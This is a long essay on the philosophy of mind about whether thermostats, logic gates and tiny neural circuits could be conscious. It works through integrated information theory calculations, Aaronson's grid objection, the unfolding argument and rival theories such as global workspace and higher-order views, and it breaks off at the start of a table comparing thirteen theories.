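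The notes also give some illustrative numbers. A human might fit "conscious" by 99% and an electron by about 0.01%, while a turtle might fit "mammal" by 0.1%. A turtle resembles mammals in having lungs and a backbone, but it produces no milk, and we learn nothing new about turtles from the percentage. By the same reasoning, an electron would also slightly fit both "in agony" and "in bliss". So its non-zero fit with "conscious" seems to come from how we have decided to measure fit, and is no evidence that there is anything it is like to be an electron.

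Tomasik more or less agrees, writing that panpsychism is "always an attribution on our part". He suggests calling a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. But under that definition, someone with no concern for electrons could correctly say that electrons have no consciousness. We also couldn't use consciousness to work out what deserves our concern, because we would need to know how much concern we felt about something before we could say how conscious it was.

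### Can there be a threshold?

Muehlhauser's view also has a difficulty. Tomasik asks us to imagine changing a human-like mind a little at a time, and to say when it stops being conscious. Muehlhauser doesn't have to name an exact point, because a concept can have borderline cases and still completely exclude most things. A program that finds only some of the faces in a photograph may be a borderline case of face recognition software, but a pocket calculator isn't one. Chalmers doubted that it could be vague whether a system has experience, but he was thinking of experience as something beyond physical processes, and both Tomasik and Muehlhauser deny that it is.

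Some of Tomasik's comparisons fit Muehlhauser's view better than they fit his own. He says consciousness may be more like an orchestra than a single instrument, and that many things are not orchestras. A lone violinist, for example, is not a faint orchestra. He also discusses an objection from Augustine Lee, who points out that a car can drive but its steering wheel doesn't have a little "drive"-ness of its own. Tomasik calls this a valid point and says it may be a reason to attribute less consciousness to simple physical operations.

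Anaesthesia also seems to support a threshold for consciousness. Tomasik admits that the difference between being awake and being under general anaesthesia looks close to all or nothing. He wonders whether anaesthetics might block only the processes that let us report and remember pain, while simpler processes continue, but he has no evidence for this.

Muehlhauser needs to explain which features matter and how they have to interact. A precise line is easy to find. Tomasik considers one that someone proposed on an internet forum, Turing-completeness, which is the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. This line wouldn't be arbitrary, but he can't see why having a point of view should depend on a technical idea from computer science. Anyone who proposes a threshold has to explain why having a point of view should depend on it, and the conversation with Muehlhauser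 doesn't settle that question.

Tomasik and Muehlhauser might not differ much in practice. If Tomasik's scores fall steeply enough and he ignores the smallest ones, he would treat most things as Muehlhauser does, at least until the number of simple systems became enormous. Tomasik told Muehlhauser that he gives some weight to other theories because he dislikes the idea that suffering in fundamental physics could outweigh everything else he cares about.

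### Whether pain can depend on a word

To many people, whether a burn hurts won't seem to depend on how anyone defines "hurt". Magnus Vinding, a friend of Tomasik's, makes this objection to Tomasik's view in *Consciousness Realism* (2016). He says that if someone is being tortured, no observer's interpretation can change what it is like for them. He thinks the experience is as much a fact about the world as physical pressure is. If Tomasik were right, Vinding argues, nobody would be mistaken in claiming that what you call your suffering was really happiness.

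Tomasik first replies that our words don't change what is going on. He calls consciousness a fiction only in the sense that tables and nations are fictions. People decide which things to group under the word, but they don't invent those things. His essay on eliminativism describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat while alarm signals spread through its brain, stress hormones enter its body, and it forms powerful memories of what is happening. He finds this description almost as upsetting as the thought that the fish is in agony.

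He also thinks some descriptions are better than others. If a video-game character runs away from bullets, it is much more natural to say that it is trying to avoid them than that it is happy and wants to savour them one at a time. The character's code lowers its reward when a bullet hits and contains nothing about savouring.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that anything goes. A torture victim's behaviour, words and brain activity all indicate suffering, so someone who called the victim happy would be misusing the word. But Vinding thinks the victim's pain is a fact in its own right, and that a theory has to explain its existence, not just choose the right word for it.

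Tomasik thinks our certainty that we are conscious is like our certainty that there is a table in the kitchen, even though tables are not among the basic ingredients of the universe. His reason is that a brain can represent itself as having a special inner quality whether or not it has one. A realist such as Vinding replies that if someone seems to themselves to be in agony, they are in agony. Tomasik regards that seeming as more processing in the brain, so he and Vinding reject each other's starting assumptions.

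Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish between denying that consciousness exists and wanting scientists to stop talking about it. Tomasik has taken both positions. In a 2014 essay he insisted that consciousness exists and that "consciousness" is merely a poor concept, but in later additions he writes that consciousness doesn't exist. In *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) says he thinks his view is probably right but still sometimes wonders why he feels anything.

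The disagreement changes what it means to call a thermostat slightly conscious. When Chalmers suggests that a thermostat may have experience, he means that there may be something it is like to be one, and he could be wrong even if he knew everything about how it works. Tomasik thinks that once we know how the thermostat works, all that remains is to decide how broadly to use the word "conscious". A realist who learns that the thermostat scores 1.85 gains no further reason to think that it feels anything.

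## Integrated information theory and small circuits

For Tomasik, the thermostat's score depends on the weights someone chooses. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that there is a fact about how much experience a system has, and that we could calculate it without choosing weights, from a complete description of how the system's parts affect each other. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, has led work on the theory since 2004. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presented version 3.0, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presented the current version, 4.0.

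### From experience to physical requirements

Albantakis and colleagues start by identifying properties that every conceivable experience has, then look for physical properties that could account for them. In their example, someone wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

| Property of every experience | In the bedroom | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
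| Existence | There is an experience | Its units can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for the person having it | Its units affect one another |
| Information | It is this experience, with a white wall | Its present state picks out one particular past state and one next state |
| Integration | The left and right sides are not two separate experiences | Cutting it into parts always destroys some of its causal power |
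| Exclusion | It includes the wall in front, not the wall behind | It consists of a definite set of units |
| Composition | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Groups of units inside it have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

Proponents of integrated information theory hold that a system is conscious if and only if it meets the theory's requirements, and that its experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within it. Mood isn't one of the requirements, because they think we can conceive of an experience without a mood. So on this theory, a system could be conscious without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant.

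Albantakis and colleagues call the move from the second column to the third an "inference to a good explanation", which falls short of a proof. Someone could agree that every experience is unified but doubt that its unity consists in causes and effects. Albantakis and colleagues' argument that the requirements are sufficient for consciousness seems weaker still. They reason that a conscious system needs no other physical property because no other property is essential to experience. But a flame needs oxygen, even if heat and light are the only features that every flame has. Small circuits count as conscious only if the requirements are sufficient.

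### Two units that feed each other

The smallest loop between units consists of two units, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). At every step, each unit takes the state the other had at the previous step. This is a simplified version of Herzog and colleagues' two neurons that excite each other.

The calculation begins with a transition table. To fill it in, an experimenter would put the system into each of its possible states, including states it might never reach by itself, and record what follows.

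| State now (A, B) | Next state (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both units are on. The next step is to measure how strongly this state determines what comes next:

effect information = p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) ÷ p(next) ]

Here p(next | now) is the probability of a next state given the present one, and p(next) is its average probability over all four starting states. A system in (1, 1) is certain to stay there. Only one of the four starting states leads to (1, 1), so the average is 1/4. The effect information is therefore 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 intrinsic bits, or ibits. If several next states were possible, we would calculate a value for each and keep the highest.

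The same has to hold for the past:

cause information = p(past | now) × log₂ [ p(now | past) ÷ p(now) ]

Only (1, 1) could have led to (1, 1), so this also comes to 2.

We then check whether the two units do this together or separately. To cut the connection from B to A, we replace B's signal with a coin toss. A then has a 1/2 chance of being on at the next step, so the probability of (1, 1) falls from 1 to 1/2. The information lost is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1. A system is unified only to the extent that every cut loses information, so we look for the cut that loses the least. To compare cuts of different sizes, we divide each loss by the largest loss such a cut could cause, which equals the number of possible connections it severs.

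| Cut | Probability of (1, 1) afterwards | Loss in ibits | Possible connections severed | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From B to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The losses on the cause side are the same. If they differed, the smaller would count. All three cuts tie, and for ties the 2023 rules select the cut with the largest total loss. This makes the system integrated information, or φₛ, 2 ibits. The opposite rule for ties would give 1, so the exact number depends partly on a convention. But every cut causes some loss, so φₛ is above zero under either rule.

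Now suppose that A feeds B but B doesn't feed A, as in the two-neuron thermostat. One permitted cut replaces the signal from B to A with a coin toss. A never received such a signal, so no probability changes. The ratio inside the logarithm is 1, which makes the logarithm and φₛ both 0. A longer one-way chain also has a φₛ of 0, because cutting it in the backward direction changes nothing. In general, φₛ is 0 unless signals can travel from every unit to every other, directly or through other units.

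A loop's integrated information falls as its units become less reliable. If each unit copies its partner correctly only 90% of the time, the same formulas give the pair about 1.37 ibits. At 60% they give about 0.19, and at 50% they give zero, because each unit's state no longer depends on its partner's.

### What gets a value above zero

Networks can also lose unity because of their wiring. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) compared three networks of four noisy units. A symmetrical ring with weaker links in the reverse direction had a φₛ of 0.34. Two strongly connected pairs, weakly linked to each other, had a φₛ of 0.15, and three closely connected units with a loosely attached fourth had 0.06. They call the weak places fault lines. Herzog and colleagues' nine-neuron network would probably break up along such lines, even though it met Tononi and Edelman's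 earlier criterion. A modular network used as an example for version 4.0 of the theory splits into three separate systems.

When candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φₛ counts as conscious, and supporters call it a complex. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, two units together have a φₛ of 0.17, all three have 0.13 and one unit alone has 0.04, so the pair is the complex.

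A complex can even be a single unit. Marshall and colleagues analysed a set of eight units that divided into three complexes. One unit with a strong connection to itself had a φₛ of 0.49, while a cluster of five had 0.12 and a noisy pair had 0.06.

The ordinary thermostat might therefore score higher than its two-neuron version. At a steady 20 °C its lever stays where it is, and if we treat the lever as one unit, the formulas give it 1 ibit. At 18 °C they give zero, because the lever ends up in the heating position wherever it started. A supporter of the theory would first have to check whether the lever, which consists of a vast number of atoms, acts as one unit, and whether the air in the room belongs to the same system. If the result holds, the thermostat would have experience at a steady 20 °C but not at 18 °C.

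φₛ determines whether a system is conscious as one whole, not how much experience it has. For that, Albantakis and colleagues use a second number, Φ, which adds up the causes and effects that groups of units have within the complex. They call each link between a cause and an effect a distinction. In our two-unit loop, A is on because B was on, and A being on means that B will be on next. Cutting A off from B would reduce each of these probabilities from 1 to 1/2, so the distinction is worth 1 ibit. B's distinction is also worth 1. The two units taken together add nothing, since what they do jointly is just what each does separately.

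Causes and effects that concern the same unit in the same state form a relation. A's cause and A's effect both concern B being on, so they form a relation worth 1 ibit. B also has a relation worth 1 ibit. Φ is the sum, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits.

Φ can grow very quickly with the right wiring. A ring of six units that pass signals in one direction has a φₛ of 1.74 ibits but only a few relations. A small lattice with specialised units has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452 ibits. If Φ measures the amount of experience, that lattice has nearly 3,000 times as much experience as our loop.

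Integrated information theory doesn't imply that everything is conscious. According to the theory, a heap of sand isn't conscious as a whole, because the grains hardly affect one another. Neither is a network that only passes signals forward, however large it is. Supporters also use the theory to explain why people can lose the cerebellum with little effect on their consciousness. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but its modules have few connections with each other. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that some very simple systems may have a little experience, whereas a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even while faithfully simulating a human brain.

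### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested the theory's implications for computers on a case small enough to calculate. They compared a small circuit with a simple stored-program computer that reproduced everything the circuit did. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the original circuit has four logic gates and forms a single complex with many distinctions and relations. The computer has 117 gates, and its integrated information as a whole (φₛ) is zero.

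Findlay and colleagues also found that this didn't depend on what the computer was simulating. They conclude that a computer might simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without having our experiences. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and Koch expect a computer's Φ to be very low, in part because a transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) describes a computer as likely to break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, though a few of those parts could still be very small complexes with Φ above zero.

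According to the same work, a silicon brain whose parts affected each other much as our neurons do would be conscious in the way we are, so the material doesn't matter. Supporters of the theory therefore agree with Chalmers that a silicon brain could be conscious, but they reject computational sufficiency. They think a program can be right in every detail and still produce no experience if the hardware running it has the wrong causal structure.

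Even machines with the same number of parts can differ in integration. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses three counters, each with three binary units. All three stay in their present state when the input is 0 and move to the next of eight states when it is 1, and they produce the same outputs. They differ only in their internal wiring, but one has a φₛ of zero and splits into two smaller complexes.

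These calculations show what the theory implies, not that it is correct. Someone who thinks the right computation is enough for a mind will see the 117-gate computer as a reason to reject the theory.

### Aaronson's grid

The best-known objection is that the theory implies some large but very simple circuits are far more conscious than any human. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument on his blog in 2014, using the example of a circuit for decoding Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in stored data. Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* describes the exchange that followed.

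The argument works for a network of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If n of these gates are arranged in an expander graph, each gate has only a few connections, but any cut that divides the network into two large parts severs many connections. Φ can then grow in proportion to n. (Aaronson used an earlier definition of Φ as the information lost at the weakest cut, which is closer to today's φₛ than to today's Φ.) The gates only compare bits, and don't learn or pursue anything.

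Tononi replied with a 14-page essay in which he accepted the conclusion. He added that the gates don't need to form an expander graph, because a flat square grid of XOR gates would also be conscious. Aaronson points out that Φ for a grid grows as about √n. With a million gates in a square of 1,000 by 1,000, a straight cut through the middle severs about 1,000 connections. If the gates were in a single line, a cut could sever just one connection however long the line was, so Φ would stay near a small constant. Aaronson takes this to mean that the grid is conscious but the line isn't. Since √n has no upper limit, a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any human brain.

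Tononi says that science often overturns common sense, as it did with the belief that the sun goes round the earth. Aaronson replies that we need some clear cases before we can say what a theory is about. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would reject the thermometer, because part of what "hotter" means is that boiling water is hotter than ice. He thinks it is clear in the same way that people are conscious and walls are not, while fish and coma patients are hard cases where a theory might teach us something.

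I think the comparison with temperature only partly works, because people could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice before they had thermometers, but nobody has ever observed that a wall has no experience.

We believe that walls are not conscious because they do none of the things that lead us to attribute experience to people and animals. That is a good reason, but it is much weaker evidence that walls lack even faint experience.

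Aaronson's objection is stronger against the theory's claims about how much experience a system has than against its claim that simple systems have any. Someone who can accept that a thermostat has a faint experience may still find it incredible that a grid comparing bits has a richer experience than any human. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, says such a result could count as falsifying a theory only if we explicitly assume that very simple behaviour is evidence against a high degree of consciousness. Supporters of the theory reject that assumption because they don't think experience depends on behaviour.

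Tononi also appeals to evidence from neuroscience, such as the cerebellum. Aaronson replies that the cerebellum might have rich experiences that the rest of the brain never reports, and that if common sense can't rule out a conscious grid, it can't rule out a conscious cerebellum either. A supporter of the theory can answer that the evidence shows only that the cerebellum contributes little to the experience of the patient who is reporting it. This is still a success for the theory, which has to explain why the cortex matters to that person's experience and the cerebellum doesn't. But we can't infer from it whether some other system, in the skull or on a circuit board, has an experience that nobody reports.

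Finally, Tononi tries to make the conscious grid more plausible. When we look at a blank wall, we are aware of many places at once and of where they lie relative to each other. He argues that something physical must account for these relations, and that a grid has the right causal structure. Aaronson replies that our having an experience when we see a wall doesn't mean that the wall has experiences. He adds that we also see the points on a rope as ordered from left to right, yet the theory assigns almost no Φ to a line of gates. Tononi's argument may help explain why a brain area wired like a grid gives us an experience of space, but it doesn't show that a grid would have that experience without the rest of the brain.

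### The same behaviour without a loop

Another objection starts from the fact that the same behaviour can often be produced without a loop. For example, an alarm that reads three signals in turn and reports whether any of them was 1 can be built with or without a loop. The version with a loop uses a single OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and feeds the gate's output back into it. Once the gate is on, it stays on. The version without a loop uses two OR gates in a row. The first combines the first two signals, and the second combines the result with the third. Both alarms give the same answer for all eight possible sequences, but only the alarm with the loop can have a φₛ above zero.

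Doerig and colleagues generalised this into the unfolding argument. As Hoel explains, it relies on a mathematical result that feed-forward networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. For any network with loops, there is then a feed-forward network that responds to inputs in the same way, though it may need to be far larger. If the looped network outputs "I see red", the feed-forward one does too, but it has no integrated information. Researchers who rely on a system's reports and behaviour to find out what it experiences will get the same evidence from both, while the theory implies that only the looped one is conscious. So either the theory is wrong about one of them, or no experiment of this kind could test it.

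*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) presents two circuits that operate an electronic tollbooth, to address the suspicion that the twins differ internally in some important way. Both circuits store three bits. Each internal state of one corresponds to exactly one internal state of the other, and the transitions between corresponding states are the same. Only one circuit has feedback. If experience depends on feedback, it depends on something that makes no difference to the computation, even at the level of internal states.

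Supporters accept this and say it is the point of the theory. *What we are is more than what we do* distinguishes "being" from "doing" and argues that what a system does can't settle whether it is conscious. Supporters can also deny that the twin's words are good evidence of experience. We trust people's reports partly because we know from our own case that creatures like us have experiences to report. A feed-forward network built to produce the same words might do so without having any experiences, as a recording does.

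This seems to be a good defence against the objection that the twin refutes the theory. But if the twin's reports don't count, they can't support the theory's conclusion either, and nothing the twin could do would show that it lacks experience. The same is true of the two alarms, which can't report anything.

Johannes Kleiner and Hoel extended the argument to other theories in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). They compare a theory's predictions, which are based on a system's inner workings, with what researchers infer from the system's behaviour. If the two are independent, we can swap in a system with the same behaviour but different workings, and the predictions will no longer match the inferences. If a theory equates consciousness with behaving in a certain way, the two always agree and no experiment could count against the theory, so Kleiner and Hoel call it trivial.

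Hoel (2026) argues that theories about computation face the same dilemma. Every function that a program can compute has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory treats the original program and the shortest one differently, its predictions about consciousness won't match their identical behaviour. If it treats them the same, the original program is irrelevant. He thinks theories based on continual learning can escape the dilemma, because a fixed network can't replace one that keeps changing as it learns. He concludes that present-day language models, which stay fixed after training, are not conscious.

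A logic gate would do no better by this standard. It never learns, and a table with two or four lines describes everything it does. But the dilemma alone doesn't establish Hoel's conclusion. If no testable theory could imply that a gate is conscious, science could never establish that the gate has experience. To conclude that it has none, we would also have to assume that science could discover every fact about experience.

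### What tests on people can show about a gate

Critics had already questioned whether integrated information theory was science. According to Hoel, accusations of pseudoscience arose from a well-funded experiment that compared it with global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness involves making information widely available in the brain. In 2025, Klincewicz and colleagues challenged integrated information theory's testability, and Tononi and colleagues replied.

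*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes two versions of integrated information theory. In the "weak" version, researchers look for measurable signs of integration that accompany consciousness in brains. The "strong" version, which is the one critics challenge, identifies every experience, in any system, with a structure of causes and effects. Albantakis, who helped to develop the theory, thinks small models can connect it to things researchers can measure.

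One unusual prediction of the theory is that neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to experience, because the transition table covers what units would do as well as what they are doing. Albantakis says researchers are testing this. Another is that changing the connections between neurons should change a person's experience, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. She adds that the theory explains why consciousness fades in deep sleep and in seizures, when cortical neurons stop affecting one another in the usual way. Evidence that silent neurons contribute nothing, or that people stay fully conscious when integration collapses, would count against the theory.

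Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. The number of states doubles with each added binary unit, so 20 units have more than a million. The number of possible subsystems grows in the same way. Researchers therefore have to use rough substitutes for Φ, or work out from small examples what a type of wiring should do. When a prediction based on a substitute fails, a supporter may be able to blame the substitute rather than the theory.

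With a logic gate, by contrast, anyone can do the calculation, but no one can check the answer. Albantakis accepts that we can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Albantakis and colleagues say that one purpose of the mathematics is to extend what we learn from those adults to very different systems.

Scientists often extend a law beyond the cases they have tested, which is not wrong in itself, but two different laws could fit every result from human volunteers. Under the first, any system with φₛ above zero has some experience, as long as no overlapping system has a higher φₛ. Under the second, a system needs integration and also something else that every waking human brain has, such as a memory of recent events or a model of its own body. Both could fit because no volunteer has the integration without the rest. The laws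 imply different answers about whether two units that copy each other have any experience, and we have no reports from such systems.

Tests on people could still lower the probability that a gate has experience. If integration failed to track consciousness in humans, the theory would give us no reason to attribute experience to small circuits. If it tracked consciousness very well, that reason would become somewhat stronger, since the simpler law would have passed a test it could have failed. How much stronger depends on how much we trust simplicity when comparing systems as different as a human brain and a pair of switches.

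## Theories that require more than a simple system has

Several theories hold that consciousness requires something that human brains have and that thermostats and small circuits seem to lack. Some say it requires a way of making one piece of information available throughout the brain. Others say it requires the ability to represent one's own mental states, or being alive. If any of these theories is right, most simple systems feel nothing, however much information they carry or integrate.

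### What brains do without experience

*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) describes an experiment in which an arrow appears briefly on a screen, followed by a second arrow with a gap in the middle. With the right timing, people see only the second arrow, yet they are quicker to indicate which way it points if the first arrow pointed the same way. People can also process the meaning of a word without consciously seeing it, and learn features of an image they remain unaware of throughout an experiment.

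The brain distinguishes whether the hidden arrow points left or right, and the result affects how fast the person responds, but the person doesn't experience the arrow. Chalmers pointed out that a thermostat can also, in a small way, detect a difference and respond to it. It does much less than the brain does with the arrow, so it seems reasonable to conclude that it experiences nothing either. This is probably the best reason to deny experience to simple systems, because it relies on experiments and not only on how odd a conscious thermostat sounds.

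Someone who thinks a thermostat has experiences can reply that the hidden arrow affects only a tiny part of what the person does, whereas the temperature controls everything the thermostat does. They can also suppose that some part of the brain experiences the arrow but can't report it, as Aaronson suggested for the cerebellum. Questioning the participants can't rule that out. Still, the experiment weakens the case for the thermostat, because humans, the one kind of creature we can ask, seem able to tell two things apart and act on the difference without any experience of it.

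### One stage and a large audience

The cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes his comparison of consciousness to a theatre. A few actors perform on a lit stage while a huge audience of unconscious specialists watches from the dark. The specialists are brain processes that each do one job, such as recognising faces or controlling a hand. They compete to get their information onto the stage, and whatever wins becomes available to all of them.

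Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues turned this into a theory about neurons. Dehaene sets it out in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a public debate between supporters of rival theories. When a signal is strong enough and the person attends to it, some of the neurons with long connections across the brain suddenly become active together, which he calls ignition. These neurons encode what the person sees, while the others fall silent. The active neurons amplify the information, hold on to it and send it to distant areas, so the person can describe it or combine it with other things they know. In masking experiments, activity spreads further through the cortex when people see the target than when they don't.

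A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so it has no specialized processes that could exchange information or compete for access to a global workspace. Two neurons that excite each other don't qualify as conscious on this theory either. Dehaene counts activity in the brain's sensory areas as unconscious if it stays in local circuits and never ignites the wider network. He disagrees with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who thinks recurrent processing is sufficient for experience, with or without attention.

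### Representing one's own states

Higher-order theorists think a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. The philosopher David Rosenthal, who has defended a version of this theory since the 1980s, thinks the representation has to be a thought. On his view, people in the masking experiment have the thought that they are seeing the second arrow, but no such thought about the first, even though their brains still represent it.

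On the higher-order view, a thermostat lacks experience because nothing in it represents its own perceptions. At most, it represents the temperature of the room. Many thermostats have a light that comes on during heating and so carries information about the thermostat's own state, but a higher-order theorist wouldn't count the light as a thought.

Chalmers objected to demanding conditions of this kind because dogs have experiences and probably don't think about them. Some higher-order theorists avoid the problem by requiring less. Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, defend the perceptual reality monitoring theory, on which the brain must determine whether activity in its sensory areas comes from the outside world, from itself (as when we imagine something) or from random noise. This can happen automatically, without any sentence-like thought. A table of commitments in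 Mudrik and colleagues lists less demanding versions as compatible with experience in every animal that can monitor its own perception in this way.

### Being alive

Workspace and higher-order theorists usually accept that a machine with the right organisation could be conscious. John Searle thought organisation alone was not enough. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules for matching symbols. The man gives good answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He thought brains produce minds through their biological powers, and pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk.

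Searle thought that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is therefore false. He assumes this rather than arguing for it. His claim is also about beliefs, and a creature could have an experience without having any beliefs.

Searle never identified the biological powers that matter for consciousness, so we can't say from his view exactly what a thermostat is missing. Shevlin notes in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* that theorists like Searle can therefore consistently say that we don't know enough to judge cases very different from our own. So Searle's view gives us no reason to attribute experience to a thermostat.

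In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In his view, the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat. The predictions about the body help keep it within the limits it needs to survive, and Seth thinks that emotions and the basic sense of being a self come from them. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but it does not do so to keep itself working, and it never repairs or rebuilds its own parts.

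The view that consciousness requires life fits the fact that every creature we are confident is conscious is alive. But all those creatures also have nervous systems, and most have brains, so we can't infer from this which of these things matters. If being alive were sufficient, bacteria would have experiences. Requiring life wouldn't exclude two real neurons either, because neurons are living cells. To exclude them, a biological theorist would have to require something more, perhaps a body that the neurons regulate. Michel and Lau raise a similar question about theories that link consciousness to particular brain structures, asking whether those structures would still be conscious if isolated from the rest of the brain.

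### How few neurons are enough

Words like "workspace" and "thoughts" suggest a whole human mind, so it is easy to say that a thermostat has neither. Herzog and colleagues instead counted how many neurons a theory's mechanism would need once the theory describes it precisely.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Neurons needed | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | 2 | Each neuron excites the other |
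| Synchrony | 3 | Three connected neurons fire together |
| Winner-take-all resonance | 7 | Three neurons compete, three supply their input and one controls vigilance |
| High complexity | 9 | Three clusters of three, with weak links between clusters |

The seven-neuron network comes from Stephen Grossberg's work. Each of the three competing neurons receives signals from all three input neurons, and the one with the best match wins. The vigilance neuron sets how good the match has to be. The winner and its input then reinforce each other long enough to allow learning and working memory. Grossberg calls this mutual reinforcement resonance. He claims that all conscious states are resonant, but not the reverse, so he can accept that this network feels nothing. The argument only affects someone who treats resonance as sufficient for consciousness.

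The count for complexity is less impressive than it looks, because most of the complexity is inside the network's nine neurons, and the design allows each neuron as many states as we like. The counts for recurrence and synchrony don't rely on giving the neurons extra states.

Herzog and colleagues question the likely reply that consciousness takes a lot of neurons. They imagine a line of 10¹⁰ neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, and see no obvious reason to think it is more capable of creating consciousness than a line of three. Doerig and colleagues add that a network of millions of neurons behaves like a single neuron if all of its neurons do the same thing.

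These examples show that the number of neurons isn't enough by itself, but they don't show that it is irrelevant. Herzog and colleagues chose an arrangement in which extra neurons add very little, whereas in others they add a great deal. For example, a brain needs many neurons to recognise a thousand faces, and a theorist could require that sort of capacity without caring about the number itself.

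Large networks can't be distinguished from small ones by their kind of activity either. A network of just three neurons can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically. Intelligence also fails as a test if any single skill counts as intelligence, since a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2.

The same problem affects global workspace theory. Doerig and colleagues describe a network with two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace. Both outer neurons could send signals to the workspace, which would sustain the stronger signal and send it back to both. A handful of neurons would then have a competition between signals and a broadcast to the entire network. Doerig and colleagues add that the immune system also has parts that broadcast signals widely, though workspace theorists don't think it is conscious.

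### A camera, a processor and a monitor

Shevlin turns this kind of example into a general argument against theories that identify consciousness with a cognitive process:

1. According to some theory T, any system that implements a mechanism M has conscious states.
2. Someone could build or design a simple system S that implements M.
3. System S is not conscious.
4. So M is not sufficient for consciousness, and T is false.

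He calls this the trivial realisation argument. His example is a simple version of higher-order theory, whose requirements a programmer could meet in perhaps a weekend. She connects a video camera to a processor, which builds a model of its surroundings. She then adds a monitor with symbols for the processor's states, so that it can record that the system is in, say, visual state 12. The monitor now represents states of the processor that themselves represent the surroundings. If a representation of a representation is enough for experience, the machine is conscious.

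Shevlin expects that we could often build a trivial realisation of a theory of consciousness, because these theories describe processes that don't seem to depend on the rest of a creature's abilities, such as its drives or its general intelligence. He also points to Aaronson's grids of logic gates, which are a trivial realisation of integrated information theory, the theory with the most precise mechanism. He doesn't claim to have shown that every theory has one. Some theories are too vague for anyone to check, so he only asks what we should conclude if someone built a trivial realisation.

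A theorist could accept that the machine is conscious, but Shevlin sees two problems with this. Calling something conscious has moral implications, and many people would feel that they had to give the machine some moral status. He also reports a common view that a theory of consciousness should organise what we already believe about which things are conscious, including the belief that simple robots are not. Neither problem shows that the machine has no experience, since it could be conscious even if our obligations to it were inconvenient. The second problem matters only if our beliefs about simple machines are a good guide, and Tononi, for one, doesn't think they are.

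A theorist could instead deny that the machine has the mechanism. Rosenthal could say that the processor has only data, not genuine sensations, and that the monitor's records are not thoughts. Shevlin agrees that this is a natural reply, but it replaces a question about consciousness with a question about what makes something a thought. Once we had an answer, the programmer might be able to meet the new conditions with a machine that was still very simple. The reply is also harder to make for global workspace theory. Scientists introduced the concept of a workspace to explain consciousness, so they should be able to say what counts as one, whereas "thought" is an ordinary word that philosophers have long struggled to define.

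The remaining option is to concede that the machine has the mechanism but is not conscious, and to use the theory only to explain which states are conscious in humans. The theory then no longer explains what consciousness is, and it is incomplete even for humans, who must have something else that the machine lacks. Still, this limited use may fit the evidence best, because the experiments that support these theories compare conscious and unconscious states in people.

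Shevlin tentatively suggests judging a system by its broad abilities instead. We already connect consciousness with abilities such as general intelligence, which humans and many animals have and simple robots don't. He would try to make those connections precise and then apply them to whole systems. He admits that this doesn't settle how to tell conscious from unconscious states within one system, such as the two arrows in the masking experiment. A thermostat would certainly fail a test of general intelligence, but if we choose the test partly because thermostats fail it, the result gives us no new reason to think that they feel nothing.

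### Thirteen theories and one dilemma

Doerig and colleagues compared 13 theories using four criteria. A theory should explain cases where the same thing can be conscious or unconscious, such as the hidden arrow. It should answer the unfolding argument, which starts from the fact that networks with and without loops can behave identically. It should deal with very small networks, and with the related problem of large brains that contain billions of small networks. It should also specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious.

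| Theory | Proposed basis of consciousness | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
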